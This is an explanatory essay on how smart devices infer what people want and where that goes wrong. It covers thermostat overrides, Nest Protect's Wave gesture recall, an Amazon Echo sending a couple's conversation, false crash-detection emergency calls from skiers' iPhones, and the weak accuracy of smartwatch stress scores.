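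Overrides reduced the savings only slightly. An override canceled the whole effect, but across the sample, people overrode the thermostat during the expensive hours on only about 5% of days. Of 1,151 enrolled households, 72% never moved the feature's scale from their first choice, and 7% turned the feature off after trying it. Among those who changed the setting, nearly as many chose bigger savings as chose more comfort.

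This rate of overrides is not directly comparable with the 1.7 a day in California. Blonz and colleagues counted only changes that made the home cooler during the expensive hours on summer weekdays, while the California figure includes changes in either direction at any time of day or year. But there are also good reasons to expect fewer overrides in Ontario. The average temperature change was small enough to count as no discomfort under Mozer's formula, which ignores the first degree Celsius. In about two-thirds of the homes, people were seldom or only sometimes in during the expensive hours, and the researchers found no significant increase in discomfort there. In the other third, where people were usually at home, the temperature during the day was about half a degree Fahrenheit further from what they preferred.

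The ecobee feature also had much less to infer than Auto-Schedule, which had to work out what its owners were trying to achieve from how they turned a dial. The ecobee users had said that they wanted to save money and how much comfort they would give up for it, and the electricity company published the hours when prices were high.

The people in this experiment were not typical, since they had bought a smart thermostat and agreed to share its data with researchers. The trial also covered less than two months. Blonz and colleagues estimated electricity use from how long air conditioners ran, while Brandon and colleagues had meter readings.

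### Whether an override shows what someone prefers

Someone who programs a thermostat to 64°F for winter evenings and then turns it up to 70°F has given conflicting evidence of what they want. They may have deliberately chosen 64°F to save money, then abandoned the plan when they felt cold. Or they may have misjudged how cold 64°F would feel and corrected the mistake. A thermostat that learns from every override will move the schedule toward 70°F in either case. In the first case, this would gradually undo their plan to save money.

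Something like this happened in Yang and Newman's study. Several people had expected the Nest to work out an efficient schedule but found that it had instead recorded the changes they made for comfort. The man with the pregnant daughter thought the Nest kept his house warm for longer in winter than he would have by hand. Nest's early trials had shown that people also dislike a thermostat that chooses efficient temperatures for them. ThermoCoach avoided both problems by showing people the choice between comfort and savings when they were not already cold or hot.

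It is even harder to tell what people want when they do nothing. The redesigned Auto-Schedule took a lack of changes to mean that people were satisfied with the temperature, and took into account whether anyone was home. Yet one woman in Yang and Newman's study had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of turning down the air conditioning. Software that learned from her behavior would have inferred that she liked the house cold.

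She found the Nest easy to adjust from her phone, so when she left it alone, she was more likely to be comfortable. Easy-to-use controls make people's behavior better evidence of what they want. They also make it easier to use more energy, as a man in the same study did when he woke up freezing and turned up the heat from bed.

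## Smoke alarms and speakers that mistook movement and sound for commands

When a Nest thermostat wrongly inferred what its owners wanted from their habits, the usual result was an uncomfortable room. In November 2013, Nest began selling a smoke alarm, the Nest Protect, that could delay a fire warning if it misinterpreted a movement. The alarm was supposed to respond only to a deliberate signal, but its sensors could not distinguish deliberate movements from others. Smart speakers have the same difficulty distinguishing commands from other sounds.

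### Waving at the ceiling

Many smoke alarms have a button that silences them for a few minutes when the smoke comes from a frying pan. The alarm is often out of reach, so people look for a ladder, a chair or a broomstick, according to *Systems and methods for processing ultrasonic inputs* (Matsuoka, Minich and colleagues, 2018), a patent now owned by Google. Nest's solution was a feature called Nest Wave. On its website, the reseller Neonettech told people to stand under the alarm and wave an arm, with the hand two to eight feet away.

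The patent describes two kinds of sensor that can work together. A passive infrared sensor detects the movement of warm bodies over a wide area. Ultrasonic sensors cover a narrower area, using echoes of high-frequency sound to measure how far away an object is. The software compares the echoes with a record of the room's usual ones to detect a new object. It can then track how the object's distance changes and look for the pattern of a waving hand. The patent covers several designs, so the Protect itself may have worked a little differently.

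None of these measurements shows why someone is moving. Under an eight-foot ceiling, a range of two to eight feet reaches the floor, so a person hurrying back and forth below the alarm could produce a similar pattern, as could someone flapping a towel. A person who flaps a towel at the alarm after burning toast wants it to be quiet, just like a person who waves, but someone beating at flames with a towel makes much the same movement and needs the alarm to sound.

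The Protect gave an early "Heads-Up" warning before smoke reached emergency levels. Nest said US and Canadian regulations prevented anyone from silencing the emergency alarm. A misread wave would therefore probably have done harm by silencing the early warning while a fire was still small.

Testing the feature on ordinary alarms could easily have missed the problem. Google's *How the 2nd generation Nest Protect helps reduce nuisance alarms* cites an estimate that fire departments respond to 16 false alarms for every 10 fires, and most alarms set off by burnt toast are never reported to them. A wave under a sounding alarm therefore nearly always means the person wants quiet. But Horvitz's action threshold would be close to 1, because a late fire warning does far more harm than a few more minutes of noise.

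### The recall

After finding the fault in its own laboratory, Nest stopped selling the Protect and disabled Wave on April 3, 2014. In a letter quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm*, chief executive Tony Fadell wrote that tests had revealed a "unique combination of circumstances" in which people might activate the feature unintentionally.

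Wave was on by default, but Nest could turn it off over the internet. ACHR News' *Nest Issues Consumer Safety Notice* (2014) reports that connected alarms would lose the feature within 24 hours. Nest told owners of unconnected alarms to connect them immediately or, if they had no Wi-Fi, to stop using them and claim a refund.

On May 21 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a formal recall of about 440,000 alarms. The repair was the same remote update. The Associated Press's *Nest recalling 440K smoke alarms for safety risk* (2014) reports that the recall added nothing to what Nest had already announced.

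Nest had received no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage, according to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014). This is weak evidence that the feature was safe, because the alarm had been on sale for less than five months and few homes have a fire in that time. A family whose alarm sounded late would also have had little reason to suspect that their own movements had delayed it.

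Fadell planned to restore Wave after extensive testing and approval from safety agencies in three countries. Instead, the alarms that Nest sold from June 16 did not have it, and owners had to silence the early warning by pressing a large button. People seldom press a button on the ceiling by accident, so a press is much better evidence than a wave that they want to silence the alarm, but they may again need a broomstick to reach it. The second-generation Protect has a redesigned smoke sensor meant to cause fewer false alarms, so owners should need to silence it less often.

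### A private conversation sent to a contact

The Amazon Echo is a speaker with microphones that answers spoken requests through the voice assistant Alexa. It is supposed to ignore speech until someone says its wake word, usually "Alexa". In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) examined the software of a first-generation Echo. The software scored sounds from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to be the wake word, and woke the device at scores above 0.57, or above 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. The device then sent sound to Amazon's computers, which checked for the wake word again before interpreting the request.

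In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, told a local television station that her Echo had recorded a conversation with her husband and sent it to one of his employees. They had been talking about hardwood floors. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded*, quotes Amazon's explanation, which describes four mistakes in a row:

| What the software took the background conversation for | What the Echo did next |
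|---|---|
| The word "Alexa" | Woke up |
| A request to send a message | Asked aloud, "To whom?" |
| The name of a contact | Said the name aloud and asked, "right?" |
| The answer "right" | Sent the recording |

The employee phoned the couple and told them to unplug their Alexa devices. They had one in every room, controlling the heating, lights and security. According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, the woman said she would never plug hers in again, and a man in North Carolina had reported the year before that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent.

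Amazon called the Portland incident "very, very rare", which is probably true, but rare events still happen when a product is in millions of homes. Amazon said in 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If each device woke by mistake once a day, and one in a billion of those mistakes led to a message being sent, this would happen about every ten days.

### Why asking twice did not help

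The Echo asked for confirmation, as Bellotti and Edwards had advised for cases of doubt, but the couple did not realize it was listening. They kept talking, and the software treated what they said next as the answer.

A confirmation like this can look much safer than it is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a speaker wrongly detects a request to send a message ten times. In tests on people who were answering the confirmation question, the software mistook "no" for "yes" only 1% of the time, so its designers expect it to send 0.1 of the ten messages on average. But if people don't notice the question, they won't say no, and the software may pick up their conversation instead. If it hears something like "right" in three of the ten cases and treats that as a yes, it sends three messages, 30 times as many as the designers expected.

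A second spoken question adds less protection than it seems to, because background speech can be mistaken for an answer to both questions. Schönherr and colleagues played about six hours of noise without speech to 11 smart speakers, and none of them activated. Most accidental activations therefore probably happen while people are talking, when microphones are also most likely to pick up something that sounds like an answer.

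Checking the same sound twice can still help if the second check makes different mistakes. Schönherr and colleagues found that, for some wake words, the second check, run on the company's computers, also accepted about half of the sounds that had wrongly woken the speaker. For Microsoft's Cortana, it accepted only 8 of 197. But this check determines only whether a sound was the wake word, not whether a later "right", even if correctly recognized, was meant as an answer.

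Recognizing the owner's voice would not have helped in Portland either, because the voices the software picked up were the owners'. Requiring a tap on a phone would have stopped the message, because speech alone could not have sent it. A required tap is less convenient for people whose hands are full, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a recording.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

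Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, measured accidental activations by playing 134 hours of television shows to seven smart speakers. They played the shows twice in the US and twice in the UK, 536 hours in all. A camera recorded when the speakers lit up, and the researchers checked the subtitles to see whether anyone had said the wake word.

An Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rate for any combination of speaker and show, at 0.95 accidental activations an hour during the drama *Riverdale*. Average rates were much lower. In the US tests, the worst speaker overall woke at 54 different points in the 134 hours, or at most about once every two and a half hours. Half of the activations lasted four seconds or less, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to record something private.

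Most of the activations happened less than a quarter of the time when the researchers replayed the same passage. An owner who repeated the words to find out what went wrong would therefore usually get no response. Some of the phrases, such as "I care about" for "Alexa", sounded nothing like the wake word to people.

The measured rate of accidental activations also depends on how researchers count them. Dubois and colleagues found 51 accidental activations of the HomePod in 134 hours of audio, while Schönherr and colleagues found only 8 in 312 hours. The second team replayed each passage ten times and counted it only if the speaker woke again, which would have excluded many of the unrepeatable activations in the first study. Differences in the recordings and in the HomePod's software may also have contributed.

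Newer studies mostly measure how well software rejects unintended speech rather than how often speakers wake in people's homes. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) reports that the system's false-trigger rate rose from 2.1% to 7.8% when a television was on. The most common cause was a character asking a question, which sounds much like someone talking to a device.

In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) at Samsung tried to learn from people's reactions to the assistant's responses. If someone said "stop" or ignored the response, their software counted this as evidence that the activation was a mistake. They tested it on recordings that included 1,309 unintentional activations. At one setting, the share of these that the software wrongly accepted fell from 74.6% to 59.3%, and it also rejected fewer genuine requests. At a less strict setting, the share wrongly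 accepted rose from 44.7% to 56.8%.

These results include some of the cases used to train the software, so they may be too favorable. Saraswat and colleagues acknowledge that silence can mean the user is satisfied, and they did not test how accurately their software interpreted people's reactions. Nest's thermostat had a similar problem when it treated a lack of adjustments as a sign that people were comfortable.

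### Settlements over accidental recordings

The largest of the recent settlements, in *Lopez v. Apple*, concerns Apple's assistant, Siri. The case began in 2019 after a newspaper published a whistleblower's account. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* explains that the whistleblower worked for an Apple subcontractor, listening to recordings to check whether Siri had activated correctly. The whistleblower said that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive conversations, which the people checking the recordings then heard.

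Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle the case, so no trial decided whether it had broken the law. Fortune (2025) reports that the customers' lawyers had estimated Apple might owe about $1.5 billion if it lost at trial. A judge gave final approval in autumn 2025, and payments began in late January 2026, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple is distributing $95 million Siri settlement payouts under 'Lopez Voice Assistant'* (2026). Particle.news' *Apple Sends Siri Settlement Payments as Google Seeks Approval* reports that payments averaged about $8 per device and that Google's proposed $68 million settlement was then awaiting court approval.

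Owners notice immediately when a speaker fails to respond, but may never find out that it activated during a conversation. Complaints are therefore likely to push companies to make speakers too sensitive. Google added a sensitivity setting in 2020, but people who adjust it based on the mistakes they notice will also tend to set it too high.

### Words meant for someone else

Even a speaker that never misheard a word would sometimes respond when nobody was talking to it. In 2016 a US radio program about the Echo included the words "Alexa" and "Set the temperature to 70 degrees", and a listener's Echo reset the thermostat. Schönherr and colleagues found the same problem in 96 hours of television news. A speaker set to wake to "Amazon" activated 62 times because someone said "Amazon", referring to the company or the rainforest, and 12 times because it misheard something else.

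A command is something a person does to make a device respond. People can say the same words or make the same movements for other reasons, so a good command is one they seldom produce otherwise, especially in situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Saying "right" to confirm a message and waving to silence a smoke alarm are both poor commands by that standard.

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, argue that deciding whether to act on speech is now a bigger problem for voice agents than recognizing it. An agent should act only if the person was speaking to it, had the authority to make the request, and the software recognized their words correctly. If the agent is 95% sure of each, and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is 86%. In their example, that is just enough to act without asking when a mistake does as much harm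 as a correct action does good. When a mistake does ten times as much harm, the agent needs to be 97% sure to act without asking.

They built a separate layer of software that decides whether an agent should act, wait, ask or stay silent. In tests on recorded speech, the agent acted on 41% of remarks meant for someone else without this layer, and on 7% to 10% with it. Tone of voice seems to help. The agent acted on 7.9% of these remarks when the software judged from the sound whether a remark was meant for the agent, compared with 21.6% when it judged from a transcript.

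The agent still carried out 83 to 85% of genuine requests, assuming that its questions to the user succeeded. Latif and colleagues allow for failed questions in their mathematics, but they assume the agent then does nothing. In Portland, however, the Echo mistook background conversation for the answer and sent the message.

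## Phones and watches that call emergency services after an inferred crash

When an iPhone detects a severe car crash, it offers to call for help and calls automatically if the owner doesn't respond. This helps an owner who is unconscious. But people also fail to respond because they haven't noticed the prompt, like the couple in Portland whose Echo sent out their conversation. Since 2022, phones and watches have made thousands of emergency calls for skiers and others who were unhurt and often didn't know their device was calling.

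### How a phone infers a crash

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022 with the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. MacRumors' *Apple Executives Offer Closer Look at iPhone 14's Crash Detection* (2022) summarizes an interview in which two Apple executives, Kaiann Drance and Ron Huang, explained how it works. The phone's accelerometer can measure up to 256 g (256 times the acceleration due to gravity), because the impact in a car crash can exceed 100 g. A pressure sensor detects the change in cabin pressure when an airbag inflates, and the microphone picks up loud noise. The software also needs evidence that the phone is in a moving car, such as engine noise or a rapid change in which Wi-Fi routers are nearby.

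A combination of readings triggers the alert. Huang said the signals the software looks for after an impact depend on how fast the phone was moving beforehand. Apple designed the software to ignore minor collisions, since people can usually drive away from them. When Drance had a small rear-end collision in New York, her phone did not react.

To develop the feature, Apple's engineers attached phones to crash-test dummies and to various parts of cars, then crashed the cars. According to The Colorado Sun, they also used data from real crashes and a lot of driving. Those recordings are good evidence of what a phone's sensors register in a car, but not of what they register on a ski slope.

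After detecting a crash, the iPhone 14 originally gave its owner 20 seconds to respond. According to an early version of Apple's support page, the phone sounded an alarm and showed an alert, which the owner could dismiss or use to call for help immediately. After ten seconds without a response, the phone vibrated hard and made loud whoops, and a watch tapped its wearer's wrist. Ten seconds later, the device called the emergency services and played a recorded message, repeated every five seconds, that gave its location and reported a severe crash and an unresponsive owner. Apple turned the feature on by default.

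Fall detection is older than crash detection. KBY Technologies' *Fall detection and Emergency SOS on Apple Watch and Google Pixel Watch* (2026) explains that Apple's and Google's watches can call for help after a hard fall. An Apple Watch calls automatically only if the wearer also stays still for about a minute, so someone who gets up and walks away should not trigger a call. Apple's description of Crash Detection mentions no such test. The stillness requirement may be one reason fall detection had brought only a slow trickle of calls, as The Colorado Sun describes it, to Colorado's resort areas.

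### False calls from roller coasters and ski slopes

The first false calls came within days of the iPhone 14's release. Between September 18 and October 9, 2022, the dispatch center in Warren County, Ohio, received 12 calls from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster at the Kings Island amusement park, according to *WCPO* (2022).

Skiing caused far more false alarms. A rescuer in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023) thought the software could register a chairlift ride as a car journey. If the owner then skied down and stopped suddenly without falling, it could register the stop as a crash.

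Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski areas, received 111 automatic notifications in November 2022, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. These counts include alerts about hard falls as well as crashes. The Colorado Sun reports that 71 arrived in one December weekend and that none involved an emergency. Three other Colorado dispatch centers were each getting 15 to 30 automated calls a day.

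Mendoza (2023) reported on January 11, in *This iPhone feature caused nearly 300 false emergency calls*, that fire departments in Japan's Nagano Prefecture had received 276 false calls from skiers' devices since September. Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (2023) issued a public warning on January 20. In the city of Gujo, in Gifu Prefecture, 135 of the 351 emergency calls (38%) between January 1 and 23 were false, according to AppleInsider's *iPhone 14 Crash Detection false positives are now a problem in Japan*. Some of those false calls may have had other causes.

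Apple changed the software three times that winter, in November, February and March, but did not describe the changes, according to MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023). Apple also sent four people to watch the dispatchers in Summit County. It said its updates had reduced mistaken detections, according to Bienasz's *My Watch Regularly Thinks I've Had An Accident*. Summit County's calls rose after the November update, but this does not disprove Apple's claim, because far more people ski in January than in November.

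Later figures are harder to interpret. Accidental 911 calls in Oregon rose by 40% in the year to July 2023, but a state official quoted in *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) attributed the latest increase to an Android feature that lets people call for help quickly. That problem is more like the one Nest had with its waving gesture, since the phone responds to a command the user didn't mean to give instead of inferring an accident.

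Phones were still making false crash calls in December 2025. 1st Responder News' *iPhone Crash Detection Leads to False Alarm, Crews Respond* (2025) reports that on December 3 a volunteer fire company in Pennsylvania sent an ambulance and several other units in response to an iPhone's crash alert and found no emergency. We can't tell from one case whether such calls have become rarer.

### Why most detections can be false

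The low base rate that made the self-silencing phone wrong more often than right is a much bigger problem with crashes. Suppose that people wear or carry their devices for a total of a million days, which is about 2,700 people for a year. These invented numbers assume that they have 10 serious crashes, of which the software detects 95%, and that it also makes 100 false detections, or one every 10,000 days:

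| | Real crashes | False detections | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detects a crash | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| Device calls, if wearers cancel 90% of false alerts | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Device calls, if wearers cancel 20% of false alerts | 9.5 | 80 | 11% |

The table assumes that nobody cancels the alert after a real crash. Detecting every real crash would hardly change the first row, because 10 out of 110 is still only 9%. Halving the false detections would raise the share that are real crashes to 16%.

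The countdown prevents many more false calls. If wearers cancel nine in ten false alerts, about half of the calls are real, which dispatchers could probably tolerate. But wearers have to notice an alert to cancel it, and those who set off false alerts are unusually likely to miss them.

### When nobody notices the countdown

Skiers often keep their phones warm in a backpack or an inside pocket. A sheriff's sergeant quoted in CTIF's *Sudden stops or non urgent falls can trigger smartphone* thought this was why 20 seconds was often too short to respond. A skier also has to stop, take off a glove and find the phone, perhaps while wearing a helmet with music playing. Someone on a roller coaster may be unable to reach the phone at all.

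So the activities that produce the most false detections also make the alert hardest to notice. As with the Echo's confirmation question, tests on people who notice the alert would greatly underestimate the number of false calls. In the example above, if users cancel 20% of false alerts instead of 90%, eight times as many false calls go through.

Calling the phone back often fails for the same reason. The director of the dispatch center in Pitkin County, Colorado, told The Colorado Sun that skiers with phones deep in their pockets often didn't answer. If the owner has already missed a loud alarm from the same pocket, an unanswered call adds very little evidence that someone is hurt, though a dispatcher may take it as further evidence.

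Apple later lengthened the countdown from 20 seconds to 40. According to its current support page, the same ten-second alert is now followed by 30 seconds of louder warnings, and the phone also flashes its lights. The longer countdown gives a skier who feels the vibration more time to find the phone, but doesn't help one who never notices it. It also delays help for an unconscious driver by 20 seconds, though a conscious driver can still press a button to call immediately.

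Some people don't notice that their phone has mistakenly detected a crash until it has called emergency services. Apple tells them to stay on the line and explain that they don't need help. If they hang up instead, the dispatcher can't tell whether the call was a false alarm or the owner has passed out.

### Calls that reached people who needed help

These features have also brought help to people who could not easily have called for it. In July 2026, Heisler reported in *Apple Watch SOS Feature Helps Save A Man Who Was Knocked Unconscious* that an Apple Watch had helped responders reach a mountain biker after a crash left him unconscious and seriously injured. Treating silence as a yes works best in this situation, because an unconscious person cannot answer a confirmation question.

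That month a man in Cincinnati also credited his Apple Watch with saving his life after he collapsed at home (Miller, 2026, *Man credits Apple Watch with saving his life after collapsing at home*). People can lie on the floor for a long time after a collapse at home, especially if they live alone, so an automatic call may help more there than on a busy road, where another driver would probably call.

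Dispatchers have also seen benefits. The week The Colorado Sun reported on the false calls, two iPhones alerted the center in Vail at the same moment, and both owners had been in a car crash. The Pitkin County director said that watches had helped his team find injured hikers. In February 2023, Apple said that Crash Detection had already helped save several lives (MacRumors, 2023).

Some of the useful calls came from ski slopes, where the software had wrongly inferred a car crash. The dispatch supervisor in Summit County, Utah, told KPCW (2022) that her center got 20 to 25 alerts on a busy day. Most were not serious, but some allowed her to send ski patrol to injured people.

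A manager of Minnesota's 911 program bought her mother a phone and watch that could call for help after a fall, and felt reassured by them, according to the Minnesota Department of Public Safety. This reassurance is a benefit even if the watch never makes a call, but only if the watch would work when needed.

These cases show that the features can help, but not how often. The reports can't show what would have happened without the device, and journalists are more likely to write about a rescue than about a crash that a phone missed. Apple acknowledges that Crash Detection cannot detect every crash.

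### Costs for people who do not own the device

When a phone wrongly silences itself or a thermostat wrongly leaves a room cold, the mistake mainly affects the owner, who can turn the feature off. A false emergency call has almost no effect on the owner, and Apple doesn't pay for it. The burden falls on dispatchers, rescuers, taxpayers and anyone else who needs an ambulance at the time. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality.

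Summit County, Colorado, had a policy of never ignoring a call. If the device's owner didn't answer a return call, a deputy contacted ski patrol, who went to check the location. Cook County, Minnesota, has only one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the local jail's inmates. An official there estimated that the county had spent nearly 30 hours on false calls, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*.

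Delays to other callers could be more serious. Colorado's dispatchers answer 911 calls in the order they arrive, so they may answer an automatic call from a skier's phone before a call about a heart attack. Pitkin County usually had one or two people taking calls, and they sometimes put emergency callers on hold to answer a call from an iPhone.

Suppose a center with one dispatcher gets 20 false calls during an eight-hour ski day, and each takes ten minutes to handle. The dispatcher would spend 200 of the 480 minutes on them, so about 40% of other callers would find the line busy unless the dispatcher put the automated call aside.

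Repeated false calls may also make dispatchers less careful. Trina Dummer, who ran the Summit County center, said the constant alerts were desensitizing her staff a little. In neighboring Grand County, dispatchers often judged that a call was false and did not call back unless something else suggested trouble. They knew the ski slopes and so had context that the phones lacked, but they might have dismissed a call from a seriously injured skier's phone.

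The recorded message made this judgment harder because it stated that the owner "was in a severe car crash" without indicating how likely that was. A message that also gave the phone's speed before the impact, or reported that the phone was still moving, would help a dispatcher decide what to do.

A dispatch director proposed that Apple run its own call center, according to Advisory Board's *Are Apple devices overwhelming emergency dispatchers?* (2023). Apple's staff could try to reach the owner and pass on only the calls that seemed real. This would delay help after a real crash, and the staff would have the same trouble reaching skiers. But Apple would have to pay to handle the false calls, so it would have a stronger reason to prevent them.

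### Whether the rescues justify the false calls

If staff time were the only cost, a few saved lives could justify a very large number of false calls. Summit County, Colorado, received 973 automatic notifications from November to January. If each took ten minutes to handle and staff time cost $100 an hour, the total would have been about $16,000. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which is over 600 times as much.

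This calculation leaves out the delays. If false calls hold up an ambulance for someone else and that person dies, the loss is as large as the gain from a rescue, and it falls on someone who never chose to use the feature. Ignoring the delays therefore makes the feature look better than it is, though counting only the false calls makes it look worse.

The rescues also don't justify false calls that Apple could prevent without losing any rescues. For example, the software could require stronger evidence on a roller coaster, where the park's staff would see a serious accident anyway. Ski slopes are harder because some alerts there have led patrollers to injured people. The weekend with 71 calls and no emergencies is weak evidence that such alerts are useless. If 4% of calls were real, 71 in a row would all be false about one time in 18.

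Deciding how sensitive the software should be requires knowing what responders found after each call, whether someone else had already reported the accident, how long other callers waited, and how many serious crashes the software missed. Dispatch centers have some of this information, but not always in a usable form. The Durango Herald reported that misdialed and abandoned 911 calls at one Colorado center had risen by 25% in a month, but the center did not record which calls came from automatic features.

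Apple's *Improve Safety Features & Privacy* says the company collects sensor readings, safety alerts and people's responses to those alerts from users who agree. Apple could use this data to calculate how many people cancel alerts on roads and on ski slopes. But when someone doesn't respond, Apple would need to match its records with what the responders found to tell whether the owner was unconscious or had the phone in a backpack.

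A randomized trial could then test the length of the countdown. Apple could give some consenting users 20 seconds and others 40, and participating dispatch centers could record the outcome of each call. If the longer countdown prevented few false calls from ski slopes, Apple would have little reason to make unconscious drivers wait the extra 20 seconds.

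## What wearable sensors reveal about activity, stress and mood

A phone can measure a skier's sudden stop correctly and still mistake it for a car crash. Watches and phones also estimate things that no sensor measures, such as how stressed their owners feel, and researchers have used them to look for depression. These estimates are much less accurate than estimates of what the body is doing.

### Recognizing physical activity

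In *Activity recognition from user-annotated acceleration data*, an early benchmark by Bao and Intille (2004), 20 people each wore five small accelerometers while doing everyday tasks, such as walking and folding laundry, with no researcher watching. The best software tested identified the activity 84% of the time, while random guessing among the 20 activities would have been right about 5% of the time. The software could recognize some activities using other people's data, but seemed to need examples from the wearer for other activities.

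Scores usually fall when researchers test such software on new people. Many early studies randomly divided short stretches of their recordings between training and testing, so the software had already learned from the people in the test. The Carnegie Mellon study of interruptibility had the same weakness. According to *HARENA* (2026), a benchmark for activity recognition on small devices, avoiding this overlap lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

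Software that recognizes activities from wearable sensors tends to do worse on a new dataset, where the devices and instructions differ as well as the people. *BenchHAR* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 datasets and tested software on eight basic activities, including sitting, running and climbing stairs. It measured the F1 score, which combines the share of the software's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. Software typically scores over 80% when its training and test data come from the same dataset, but the best method scored 61% on datasets it had not been trained on.

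Activities are even harder to recognize in daily life. In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 younger adults who followed researchers' instructions with 13 people aged 61 to 90 who wore a watch for a week of ordinary life. The researchers trained six kinds of software on everyone in a group except one person, tested each one on that person, and repeated this for every person in the group. F1 scores were 76% to 82% for the younger group and 34% to 57% for the older one.

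These groups differ in both age and setting, so comparing them does not show how much each matters. One 62-year-old also followed the scripted instructions, and the software scored about 21 points higher on that person than on the older group in daily life. A good part of the gap may come from the setting, though one person is too few to be sure. Rare activities were especially hard to recognize. The software with the smallest gap between the groups scored 81% on sitting in the older group but 13% on lying down, which made up less than 2% of that group's data.

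Much larger datasets have helped. In *SensorLM*, Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025) trained software on 59.7 million hours of watch data from more than 103,000 people. They paired each day of readings with an automatically written description, such as a note that the wearer had cycled outdoors between certain times. The software could then match new readings to the closest of 20 activity names. On average, it recognized 31% of the examples of each activity. Google's general-purpose language model Gemini 2.0, which received the readings as a table, recognized 7%, barely better than chance.

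With a layer trained on labeled examples, the same software did far better on activity than on anxiety. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for activity and 0.65 for anxiety. AUROC is the probability that the software gives a higher score to a random real case than to a random example of something else, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the anxiety test, the software had to identify whether a person had reported anxiety as a medical condition, which may not show much on any particular day. The descriptions used in training also mattered. Software trained only on summary statistics scored 0.76 for activity and 0.67 for anxiety, while software trained on descriptions that named activities scored 0.95 and 0.65. Those descriptions also included any moods that people had logged, but recognition of anxiety did not improve.

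### What a stress score responds to

About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University (2025), and many of these watches display a stress score. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 calculates a score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, using movement, heart rate and heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies). Garmin has not published the formula in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it.

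When the body is aroused, whether by fear, worry or excitement, the heart beats faster and its rhythm usually varies less. According to Android Authority, Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden, told a reporter that his Garmin had shown stress while he exercised at the gym and while he caught up with an old friend at a wedding. Garmin acknowledges that interpreting stress is not straightforward, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025).

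Software can detect stress fairly well in a laboratory, where researchers decide when people are stressed. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) reports results on WESAD, a dataset with recordings of 15 people at rest, amused and under stress. One version of its software was right 88% of the time on average, but accuracy for individuals ranged from 70% to nearly 100%.

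Daily life gave a very different result. For Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, students in the Netherlands wore the Garmin watch for 85 days and answered short surveys on their phones four times a day. The researchers had enough data to analyze 781 of them for tiredness, 730 for stress and 709 for sleep. They checked whether the watch's numbers rose and fell with each student's own answers, which ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much):

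| Survey statement | Measure from the watch | Strength of link | Change in watch measure per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 0.26 | 20 minutes more |
| "I feel tired right now" | "Body battery", 0 to 100 | −0.08 | 1.6 points lower |
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 0.03 | 0.5 points higher |

If a student went from feeling no stress to feeling extremely stressed, the watch's score would rise by only about three points out of 100. Time of day mattered far more, with evening scores averaging 23 points higher than those at the first survey of the morning.

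The link also varied from student to student. If these differences follow a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, the score tended to be lower for about a third of the students when they felt more stressed. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 ways of matching the watch's readings to the surveys, using between 15 minutes and four hours of data, and found a weak link in all of them.

Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations besides excitement. The body can be under strain without the person feeling stressed. In an earlier study they cite, heart rates and Garmin stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The formula may also hide real differences. About 57% of all the scores fell between 0 and 25, which counts as resting, and many were exactly 25. The researchers speculate that Garmin did not want to tell people too often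 that they were stressed.

*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that plain heart rate was more strongly linked to reported stress than Garmin's score was, which supports the suspicion about the formula.

The surveys had faults too. A single question cannot cover everything people mean by stress, and the students' answers averaged only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation for the watch to match. The project had also excluded people with moderate or severe depression. Siepe and colleagues add that the watch's score might still help predict later problems because it contains information that people's own reports do not.

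### Depression detectors tested on other years

Researchers have looked for signs of depression in weeks of behavioral records, because people with depression often sleep badly, go out less and see fewer people. Many published methods worked well on the data their developers had collected. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether these methods would work on other people. The team included Anind Dey and Jennifer Mankoff, who had earlier studied how users could correct a system's guesses.

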